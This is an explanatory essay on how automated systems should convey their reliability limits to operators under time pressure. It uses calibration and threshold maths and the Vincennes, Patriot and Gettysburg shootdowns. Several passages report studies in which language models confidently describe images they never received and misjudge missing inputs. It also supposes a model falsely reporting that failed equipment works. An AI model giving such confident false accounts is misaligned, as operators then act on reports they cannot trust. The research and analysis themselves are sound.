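# How AI systems should tell time-pressured operators what they cannot do reliably

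## What it means for a machine to report the limits of its competence

Automated systems classify, diagnose and recommend in settings where people have only seconds or minutes to act, such as air defence, emergency medicine, aviation and spaceflight. The operator is the person who must act on the system's output, override it or ignore it. No such system is equally reliable under all conditions. A competence limit is a condition under which the system's output is no longer reliable enough for the decision at hand. A self-assessment is whatever the system reports about the reliability of its own output, such as a percentage, a warning light or a refusal to answer. Engineers, psychologists, physicians and decision theorists have studied how systems should present self-assessments to operators, but they have not settled on one form.

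Suppose a paramedic in an ambulance has just run an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, on a patient with chest pain. Software reads the tracing and reports a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. A hospital that can reopen the artery is forty minutes away, and an ordinary emergency department is ten minutes away. The driver needs to know where to go within a minute. The paramedic already knows that the software is usually right. Some indication of whether it is wrong this time, and what to do if it is, would help.

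### Three sources of unreliability

The tracing may be ambiguous. Inflammation around the heart can produce a pattern much like that of a blocked artery, and a cardiologist might hesitate over it too. The patient may also fall outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which someone has shown the system to work. If the developers tested the software only on adults without pacemakers, its good record is little evidence that it will work on a patient who has one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a usually reliable diagnostic system may not fail safely on an unfamiliar case, and may keep making confident errors that a busy clinician does not question. Finally, the input may be faulty because an electrode has come loose, the tracing is twenty minutes old, or the device has filed the previous patient's tracing under this patient's name.

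Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, makes a similar distinction for machine-learning models in general. He separates the errors a model makes even under good conditions, the further errors that poor data add, and those that come from using the model outside its intended scope, as when a recogniser tested on German traffic signs is used on American roads. The distinction matters to the operator because the remedies differ. An ambiguous case calls for other evidence, a case outside the model's scope calls for setting the output aside, and a faulty input may need only a new tracing, which takes seconds.

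Faulty input is also the condition that a model's confidence is least likely to reveal, because a classifier computes its confidence from the input it receives. If the tracing belongs to someone else, it may still be clean, complete and typical, with nothing in it to show the mistake. The software may then assign 98% to "heart attack" and be right about that person rather than the patient.

A model's confidence often stays high even when its input is visibly poor. Kläs explains that many training methods discard information such as an image's low resolution because it does not help the model recognise the object, although an estimate of uncertainty needs it. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes making that estimate in a separate monitor, which surrounds the model and checks input quality and scope using information, such as location, that the model may not receive.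 Engineers at NASA's Mission Control took a related approach in the 1990s. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe diagnostic software for the Space Shuttle's engines that treated a broken sensor as one possible explanation of a reading. Experienced controllers already suspected the gauge if it climbed when physics allowed the quantity only to fall.

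AI models can fail to report that an input is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models described visual details with full confidence more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis from a nonexistent ECG, Gemini-3-Pro often named the same kind of heart attack as the one on the paramedic's screen. The same thing would happen if an image failed to upload.

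Lost information explains only part of this. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, LLaVA-1.5, a written description in place of each picture. Accuracy fell from 88% to 72% while confidence stayed high. When they generated a new picture from the same description, which could add no facts about the original, accuracy recovered to 84%, so the lack of an image input had itself caused part of the drop.

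Newer models still have this weakness. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, one of two inputs, asked what they would answer with both, and then supplied the other. When the task was to assign genres to films from a plot summary and a poster, the missing input changed the answer in 70.1% of cases in the median setting. The median rate of change the models predicted did not exceed 9.6% on any task. A difference of one genre counted as a change, and the new answer was not necessarily better, so these figures do not measure error. They do show that a model's statement that it has enough information is weak evidence that it does. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine models were given images with an essential part missing. They correctly reported the part as not visible in 40% to 70% of cases,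 compared with nearly 98% for human annotators.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A self-assessment given as a percentage can have two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a system can have either without the other. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

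Three hypothetical systems each read 70 of 100 tracings correctly. System A reports 70% confidence on every tracing. It is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't show which readings are more likely to be wrong. System B reports 90% on fifty tracings and reads 45 of them correctly, then reports 50% on the other fifty and reads 25 correctly. It is also calibrated, and its figures show the paramedic which readings are less reliable. System C reports 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. Its figures rank every correct reading above every wrong one, but a paramedic who takes them at face value will trust all thirty errors.

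Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. System A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, System B scores about 0.74, and System C scores a perfect 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published values for language models answering factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. System B is therefore typical. Its confidence signal is useful, but many errors remain among its confident answers.

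Calibration holds for a particular population of cases. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points with the picture and 25 with only the description. A manufacturer can publish an accurate calibration figure based on complete, correctly labelled tracings, but that figure may not hold for a tracing with a loose electrode.

The base rate, meaning how common a condition is among the cases the system sees, also affects how often an alarm is right. Suppose the software flags 90% of heart attacks and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. If one patient in ten is having a heart attack, 1,000 patients produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm is right two times in three. If only one in a hundred is, 1,000 patients produce 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so an alarm from the same software, with the same label on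 the screen, is right about 15% of the time.

### When to act, and what waiting costs

Whether 67% or 15% is enough to act on depends on the price of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the patient has a blocked artery. Write C_FA for the cost of a false alarm (a long drive and a surgical team called out for nothing) and C_M for the cost of a miss (a patient with a blocked artery at the wrong hospital), and let a correct decision cost zero. Acting then costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and not acting costs p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

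(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_M)

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

The right-hand side of the last line is the action threshold. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The paramedic should therefore make the long drive on the alarm that is right 67% of the time, but not on the one that is right 15% of the time. For a weapon, a false alarm may be far worse than a miss. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, so a confidence of 70% is enough to choose a hospital but not to fire.

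Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to cases where a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. The paper derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the upper one, and order the test only between them, where its benefit outweighs its risks.

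Under time pressure, the delay a test causes also counts against it. Set C_FA at 1 and C_M at 4, and let each minute of delay in treating a real heart attack add a loss of 0.1. A cardiologist on the phone can settle the question in two minutes and is never wrong. At p = 67%, the call saves 0.33 on average by preventing needless drives and loses 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.13, through delay, so it is worth making. If the cardiologist needs six minutes, the loss from delay rises to 0.40 and the ambulance should leave without waiting. At p = 95%, even the two-minute call loses more than it saves. Delay also raises the threshold for acting. After ten minutes, acting on a real heart attack saves 3 units instead of 4, so the threshold rises from 20% to 25%.

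*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991; online edition 2013) describes a program called Protos that makes this trade-off. An emergency physician estimated how much risk each second without treatment added, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Protos refined its probability estimate only as long as the benefit of refining it outweighed the risk of the delay. In one case, a possible respiratory failure whose treatment was itself dangerous, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against treating. When the risk from delay was set lower, it ran for 40 seconds. Computers are much faster now, but operators still take seconds to read a screen, so the same trade-off applies to their reading time.

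*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) distinguishes situations where the harm from delay grows steadily from those with a known deadline, before which waiting does little harm, and those with an unknown deadline. An operator watching an unidentified aircraft approach often faces an unknown deadline, and cannot tell whether there is time to check.

### Following the machine too much or too little

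These calculations assume that the operator gives the machine's output its proper weight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides its results into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Expertise gives only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

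The opposite failure is disuse, the neglect of an aid that would have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes studies in which students looked at each slide of terrain for three quarters of a second and judged whether it contained a camouflaged soldier. When students saw an automated detector's answer first, they erred more often by following it when it was wrong than by ignoring it when it was right. In other studies, they saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's, and 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose their own. The order of presentation probably matters, but the comparison is loose because one measure came from answers to individual slides and the other from a single choice at the end.

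Both failures occur in real emergencies. Kahn and colleagues see automation bias in the Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and a bias towards human judgement aboard the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after misreading correct data. A self-assessment that only raises or lowers operators' overall trust in the system will make one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

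### What a good report must do

A machine's self-assessment has to be true under present conditions, including the state of its inputs. It should also avoid false precision. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) points out that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

A machine's report of its limits must also be usable in the time available. Horvitz and Barry subtract a penalty for reading time from the value of the information. Their display for Mission Control enlarged the data on the engine in trouble and kept every other panel in its usual place, so that controllers did not have to search.

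The information must also bear on the choice. By the same measure, information that leaves the best action unchanged is worth nothing at that moment, however accurate it is. With a threshold of 20%, the paramedic gains nothing from learning that the probability is 90% rather than 70%. Learning that the tracing is twenty minutes old could change the decision, and the paramedic would also know what to do next.

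There are four positions on what form such a report should take. Advocates of graded confidence want a probability, because the confidence needed to act varies between decisions and the operator needs a figure to compare with it. Advocates of abstention and handover want the system to withhold its answer when confidence is too low and pass the case to a person. Designers who distrust summary figures would show the operator the evidence itself, with its source, age and gaps. Others would decide before an emergency under which conditions anyone may rely on the system. These groups disagree about whether a system can detect the limits of its competence as events unfold, especially when the fault is in the input; how much an operator can read and weigh in a few seconds; how much harm a refusal does when nobody else has time to decide; and how much of an emergency anyone can foresee.

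## What the Vincennes and Patriot systems did not tell their crews

Official inquiries into four mistaken shootdowns, in 1988, 2003 and 2024, record in some detail what the equipment measured and what information reached its operators. Organisations with a stake in the outcome conducted most of them, so the inquiries' judgements about blame need more caution than their technical findings.

All of these cases involved identification friend or foe (IFF). An IFF set sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on board replies. Military aircraft use several modes, one of them encrypted, and share another with civil air traffic. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the signal may not have been sent in the right mode.

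### Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The airliner headed towards the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, killing all 290 people aboard. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

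Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the American ship USS Stark the year before, and commanders had since received clearer authority to fire first. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault around the Fourth of July. The airliner was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, did not answer radio challenges, and was approaching at five to six miles a minute. Its first label on the ship was "unidentified assumed hostile".

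The ship's combat system, Aegis, links radar, computers, displays and weapons. It tracked the airliner, but a sailor had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The identification supervisor interrogated the airliner's transponder through a console with a range gate, which limits replies to those from a chosen distance. He had placed the gate over the Bandar Abbas area. The console showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14.

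The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The gate did not follow the aircraft the supervisor had selected, so he had to keep moving it by hand. If he left it over the airfield, it could have picked up a reply from another aircraft there. Crowe thought this possible because the atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far. The reading would then have been genuine but attached to the wrong aircraft, and a confidence figure for the code would not have exposed the mistake. The supervisor needed to know that the gate was no longer on the aircraft he had selected.

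The other error concerned the airliner's altitude. Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Shortly afterwards, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, and three other sailors came to believe the same, though perhaps not independently. The recorded data show that it was climbing and was above 13,000 feet when the missiles left the ship. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first wrong report.

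The ship's large screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To see a trend, a sailor had to compare successive altitudes, and the officers had to shift their attention between displays. A proposal to give Aegis a rate-of-change indicator had failed. In the Department of Defense report, Crowe asks the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. After visiting a mock-up of the system, he also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

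The investigators could not explain why four people believed the airliner was descending when the sensors had recorded no descent. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, attributed much of the discrepancy to stress. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, supports an explanation that Rogers put forward. Aegis gives each object it tracks a number. In this reconstruction, the airliner's number changed, its old number was given to another aircraft, and the system did not alert the crew. Anyone who called up the old number would have read accurate altitudes for the other aircraft.

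Dotterway compared the ship's recorded altitudes, ranges and times with those that witnesses remembered, and concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. This would explain both the accurate recordings and the sailors' sincere testimony. But it relies on memories of a few frightening minutes and on interviews with the officer who had most to gain from it, so it is plausible but not established. If it is right, both errors were of the same kind. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as misreading correct data, but the crew may instead have read correct data about the wrong aircraft.

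Crowe doubted that either error changed the outcome. An attacker can transmit a civil code or, like the Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships that April, no code at all. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Without the F-14 label, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that he had to assume was hostile. These points are reasonable, but Crowe considers each error separately, and two errors that support the same wrong conclusion can change an outcome even if neither would do so alone.

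An invented example shows how. Suppose a fighter and an airliner are equally likely at first. A fighter is four times as likely as an airliner to produce a military code, and an airliner is twice as likely as a fighter to show only a civil one. A descent is three times as likely from a fighter, and a climb three times as likely from an airliner. If the two clues are independent, the odds multiply:

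- both readings correct: 1/2 × 1/3, or odds of 1 to 6 (14%) that it is a fighter
- wrong code only: 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3 (57%)
- wrong altitude trend only: 1/2 × 3, or 3 to 2 (60%)
- both wrong: 4 × 3, or 12 to 1 (92%)

With the 90% action threshold used earlier for a weapon, only the two errors together lead to firing. Rogers's threshold was probably much lower, because he could have lost his ship by wrongly holding fire. Crowe's view implies that it was lower than the probability Rogers would have reached with correct readings. If so, a better display would not have saved the airliner, and preventing the shootdown would have required different rules of engagement or keeping airliners and warships apart.

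Crowe also concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". It had collected accurate data, and nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. But he recommended more work on its displays. A display can meet its specification and still require a crew to compare numbers by eye when they have twenty seconds to make a judgement, so his finding leaves open whether the specification suited a crew in that position.

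### Patriot and the Tornado, 22 March 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Unlike Aegis on the Vincennes, its computer classified the objects its radar tracked. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute. They sent an IFF interrogation, received no reply and fired, as their rules allowed.

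The symbol showed the computer's conclusion but not the reasons for it. The computer had compared the Tornado's flight profile and lack of an IFF response with criteria meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the aircraft met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The screen showed the same symbol for a loose match with a generic category as for a close match with an Iraqi missile.

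The board expected that the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting would have taken time the crew needed to defend themselves, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They would have needed some reason to doubt the symbol before accepting that risk.

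The lack of an IFF reply should have been a weaker reason to fire than it seemed. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain why they had trouble getting the codes. Without that equipment, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

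"No reply" could therefore mean that the object was a missile, an aircraft with a broken transponder, or an aircraft that the battery had not interrogated in a mode its transponder could answer. The battery's equipment could in principle have distinguished the last case from the others by reporting whether its codes were loaded, which is a fact about the equipment itself and requires no estimate of probability.

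It might not have saved the Tornado, however. The Ministry of Defence summary says the aircraft's IFF most likely failed to respond because it lost power, which could have disabled Mode 1 too. The board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more probable.

The Tornado's crew also lacked a warning. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly. But there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. Investigators learned that some power failures in the IFF might not trigger a cockpit warning. The coalition had procedures for an aircraft returning without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

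Of the missing reports in these incidents, this one probably had the best chance of changing the result, because it concerned a single component, the crew would have had time to respond, and a procedure already existed. Even so, the board found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a live check of the equipment with a control authority after each take-off. A live check would confirm that someone else receives the equipment's replies, which the crew cannot tell from the position of a switch.

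### The second Patriot shootdown and the disputed count

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The computer had produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The launchers were on standby, so people should have had another decision to make before anything fired. But the order to make them ready amounted to an order to fire, because the system was set to engage automatically. A warning that the track might be false would have helped the crew, and so would a clear statement of what their next command would do.

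The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which the system has to run largely automatically. But the 30 days of war involved nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

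The board judged that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of those nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. This record explains why crews had been taught to trust the software, and why the board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions rather than abandoning automation. Doing so would require changing software, displays and training together.

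Sources give different error rates for Patriot because they count different incidents. The board lists three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot fired at friendly aircraft. In the third, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and attacked it. Adding the first two to the nine missile engagements gives 11 Patriot engagements, of which 2, or 18%, were aimed at friendly aircraft. Including the third incident gives 3 out of 12, or 25%, but this wrongly counts an attack on Patriot as one of Patriot's own engagements.

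Neither percentage is the chance that Patriot would mistake a passing aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Because real targets were so rare, even a very low error rate per observation could produce a high error rate per engagement.

### Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

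More than twenty years later, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by Houthi forces in Yemen. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and another passed just behind the second jet. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, and much of the public information about the equipment comes from passages quoted in the press.

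The ship's systems for identifying aircraft had been failing for some time. Investigators found that Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the link went down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown and came back roughly two hours before the ship fired. The IFF system also had intermittent faults. Old returns stayed on the display, replies in one mode did not appear, and replies did not match tracks from the network that pools radar data.

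The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had changed while the jets were returning to the carrier, and the new operators had not heard about the malfunction. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

Other people, including some on the ship, had known of the problems, but those who had to decide within minutes had not. Early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system the ship used to exchange tracks and identifications with others, according to Business Insider. Several watchstanders later described the frequent IFF faults to investigators, yet TWZ reports that information about the failures had not properly reached the chain of command. It is not publicly known whether the consoles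 displayed a fault message that night.

Intermittent faults are hard to report well. A warning given at the start of a watch may be out of date an hour later, and crews may start to ignore one that comes and goes. An old return left on a screen is worse, because the crew can mistake it for a current one unless the display shows its age. The ship's other sources were weakened at the same time. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. A sailor who doubted one source therefore had few reliable ones to check it against.

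The investigators rejected faulty equipment as an excuse for the decision. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they found watchstanders across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism applies better to the sailors who knew the technology was failing and did not pass it on than to those who had not heard.

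The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is narrower still. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and leaves out the equipment, including the crew's faulty identification (IFF) system. After the incident, the Navy found that the IFF software fault extended well beyond cruisers, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

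### Stress, training, interface or procurement

Stress may make a misleading display more dangerous, but it does not explain why Mode 1 codes were missing or why a cockpit warning failed to appear. Stress and expectation are the most familiar explanation for these shootdowns. The Vincennes was turning hard at 30 knots with a fouled gun mount during a gunfight, and its crew had grounds to expect an air attack. Investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors might have impaired the Gettysburg sailors' understanding of events. But Dotterway found stress less important to the Vincennes shootdown than the first inquiry had, and the British board did not list it among the eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado.

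Training explains more of the Patriot case. The battery's crew were fully trained and did what the Army had taught them, but they had trained for generic threats and quick reactions, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The Gettysburg's crew lacked practice working with others, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group. Better training might have led either crew to look for further evidence, but they could not have learned from it which piece of equipment was failing that night.

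Explanations that focus on the display fit the Vincennes best, because the information existed but the crew had to assemble it under pressure. Crowe's recommendations supported this view, and the Navy later funded research on displays for such decisions. On the Gettysburg, a better display would have helped only if it had also received the status of the IFF and the data link. Crowe's objection that Rogers might have fired anyway also counts against this explanation.

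In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that military software becomes dangerous partly because of how armed forces buy and develop it. Established theories of accidents emphasise either the complexity of a system or the habits of the organisation that operates it, but Ding points to the years before operators receive the system, when contractors work through a fixed sequence from requirements to delivery. Crews have few opportunities to try early versions and report what confuses them, so awkward designs remain in the systems they use in combat.

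The failed proposal for a rate-of-change indicator fits this account, and so does Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years before the Patriot shootdowns. The Gettysburg case partly fits it. More than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat operations, and a senior officer quoted by TWZ spoke of working through "technical debt" in their software. But procurement cannot explain why some sailors on one ship knew about a fault that the next watch did not.

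These explanations conflict mainly over who is to blame and where money should be spent, because each implies a different remedy. They can all be causes of the same accident. A buyer accepts a display that omits something, training teaches crews to trust it, and under stress nobody looks for what is missing. The inquiries rarely test how much difference one change would have made. The British board came closest when it found that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. Crowe made the opposite kind of judgement about the altitude error, on less evidence.

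The verdicts on the two captains also differ more than the facts seem to warrant. Both acted within minutes on wrong information, in waters where attacks were frequent. Crowe found in 1988 that Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course" given what was in his mind. The 2025 investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain against everything available to him, including what his crew had failed to tell him. Under Crowe's standard, a captain who hears nothing about a fault is blameless. Expecting him to find out, as the 2025 standard does, gives commanders a stronger reason to ask about the state of their equipment before they need it.

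### From written rules to learned models

People wrote the rules that these systems followed, whereas a learned model derives its way of classifying from examples. Much of what went wrong would also have gone wrong with a learned model, because the problems arose before or after classification. A neural network connected to the Vincennes's IFF console would have received the same code from the same wrong place. One connected to the Patriot battery would have received "no reply" with no indication that the Mode 1 codes had not been loaded, unless its designers had made that a separate input. A cautious classifier would not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown if the crew did not realise that "ready" meant "fire".

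The mismatch between Patriot and the war it was used in closely resembles what machine learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it handles in use. A model trained on missile raids would face such a shift if it were used in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The comparison weakens at the classification step. After the Tornado was lost, the British board could identify the criteria the aircraft had met and judge them too broad. Engineers can narrow a written rule and check which recorded tracks still satisfy it. A learned classifier has no written criteria to inspect. Its developers can sample the inputs it labels as missiles, but retraining it to recognise descending Tornados may change how it classifies other objects.

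A learned classifier also usually produces a score, which could have distinguished a poor match from a good one. The Tornado might have scored low as a missile because it was a large aircraft descending towards its base, or high because a silent object descending towards the radar had most of the features used to identify a missile. The shootdowns do not show which score it would have received, or whether a crew with one minute would have used it. None of these systems withheld an answer and prompted a person to take over, so the incidents do not directly test abstention either.

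Language models add a risk that these crews did not face. A sailor could ask one whether the IFF was working and get a fluent answer, but the answer would be useful only if it came from a live check of the equipment. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models described images they had never received. A model with no connection to the IFF's status could similarly report that a failed IFF was working.

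## The case for reporting a graded confidence

Advocates of graded confidence want the machine to attach a probability, or a coarser measure of likelihood, to every output, including bare labels such as Patriot's missile symbol. They argue that the machine should estimate how likely its answer is to be right and the operator should decide whether that is likely enough, because only the operator knows what the consequences of a mistake would be at that moment.

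### Leaving the threshold to the operator

How much harm a mistake does can change from one hour to the next. For the paramedic in the earlier example, a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for acting was 20%. On a night when only one ambulance is left in the district, a needless long drive may be as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 50%. A tracing with a 35% probability of a heart attack justifies the drive on an ordinary night but not on this one. Software that reports only "heart attack" or "no heart attack" applies a single built-in threshold, which cannot be right for both nights.

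Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form in *U-Calibration* (2023). Their forecaster does not know what its users stand to gain or lose, and each user takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were true. A user's regret is how much worse they do with these forecasts than they would have done if told the base rate every time. If the forecasts are well calibrated, regret per decision shrinks towards zero for every user, whatever the stakes. Tuning the forecasts to a single scoring rule, such as the squared difference between probability and outcome, cannot guarantee this for every user.

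However, this benchmark is low. A forecaster who always announces the base rate meets it, as System A does in the earlier example. The theorem also concerns long runs of decisions, but Captain Rogers had to make only one.

Hydrologists and weather forecasters have argued for decades over whether to report probabilities. *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology* calls them "scientifically more honest" than single best estimates. But the National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006) describes road agencies that prefer forecasts without probabilities, because they treat the roads if there is any chance of snow or rain. When the threshold for acting is the same in every case, a designer can build it into the system and save the operator a step, so the argument for graded confidence is strongest where the stakes vary.

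### What a "missile" label was worth in 2003

Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Assume that its computer recognised every real missile and mistook a friendly sortie for a missile once in 10,000. The expected number of false alarms is 41,000 / 10,000, or about 4, and the share of "missile" labels that are right is

9 / (9 + 4.1) = 69%.

At one mistake per 1,000 sorties, there are 41 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls to 9 / (9 + 41), or 18%. Both error rates are assumptions, because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and its public summary gives no such rate.

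Under the 90% threshold used earlier for a weapon, a crew should not fire on the label alone in either case. The label would be right 90% of the time only if the computer made no more than one such mistake in the war. But if the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the label would have been right 96% of the time even from the computer that erred once per 1,000 sorties.

These percentages are averages over all "missile" labels. A graded report could give a close match a higher figure than a loose one. It would still need a base rate, and nobody knew the totals of nine and 41,000 until the fighting was over. The machine could instead report only the strength of its evidence. At one mistake per 10,000, a "missile" label multiplies the odds by 10,000, which turns odds of 41,000 to 9 against a missile into about 2 to 1 in favour. A headquarters with a wider view of the airspace could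 supply the starting odds, but a crew with one minute could hardly do the arithmetic.

### Percentages and words

The main advantage of a percentage is that an operator can compare it directly with an action threshold, and its main drawback is that it looks more exact than it is. If developers tested 100 tracings that the system had read with 83% confidence and found 83 readings correct, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 89% because of sampling error alone. Many people also don't want a number. Most customers in a survey that the National Research Council cites wanted to know how uncertain a forecast was but were much less interested in probabilities.

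Words come more naturally to people than numbers, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes, but they are more ambiguous. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If paramedics should make the long drive only when the probability is above 20%, one who takes "possible" to mean 42% will make it, while one who takes it to mean 17% will drive to the nearer hospital.

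People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Reading severity into the word undermines the division of labour, because the operator will count severity again when setting the threshold for acting, and so act too readily.

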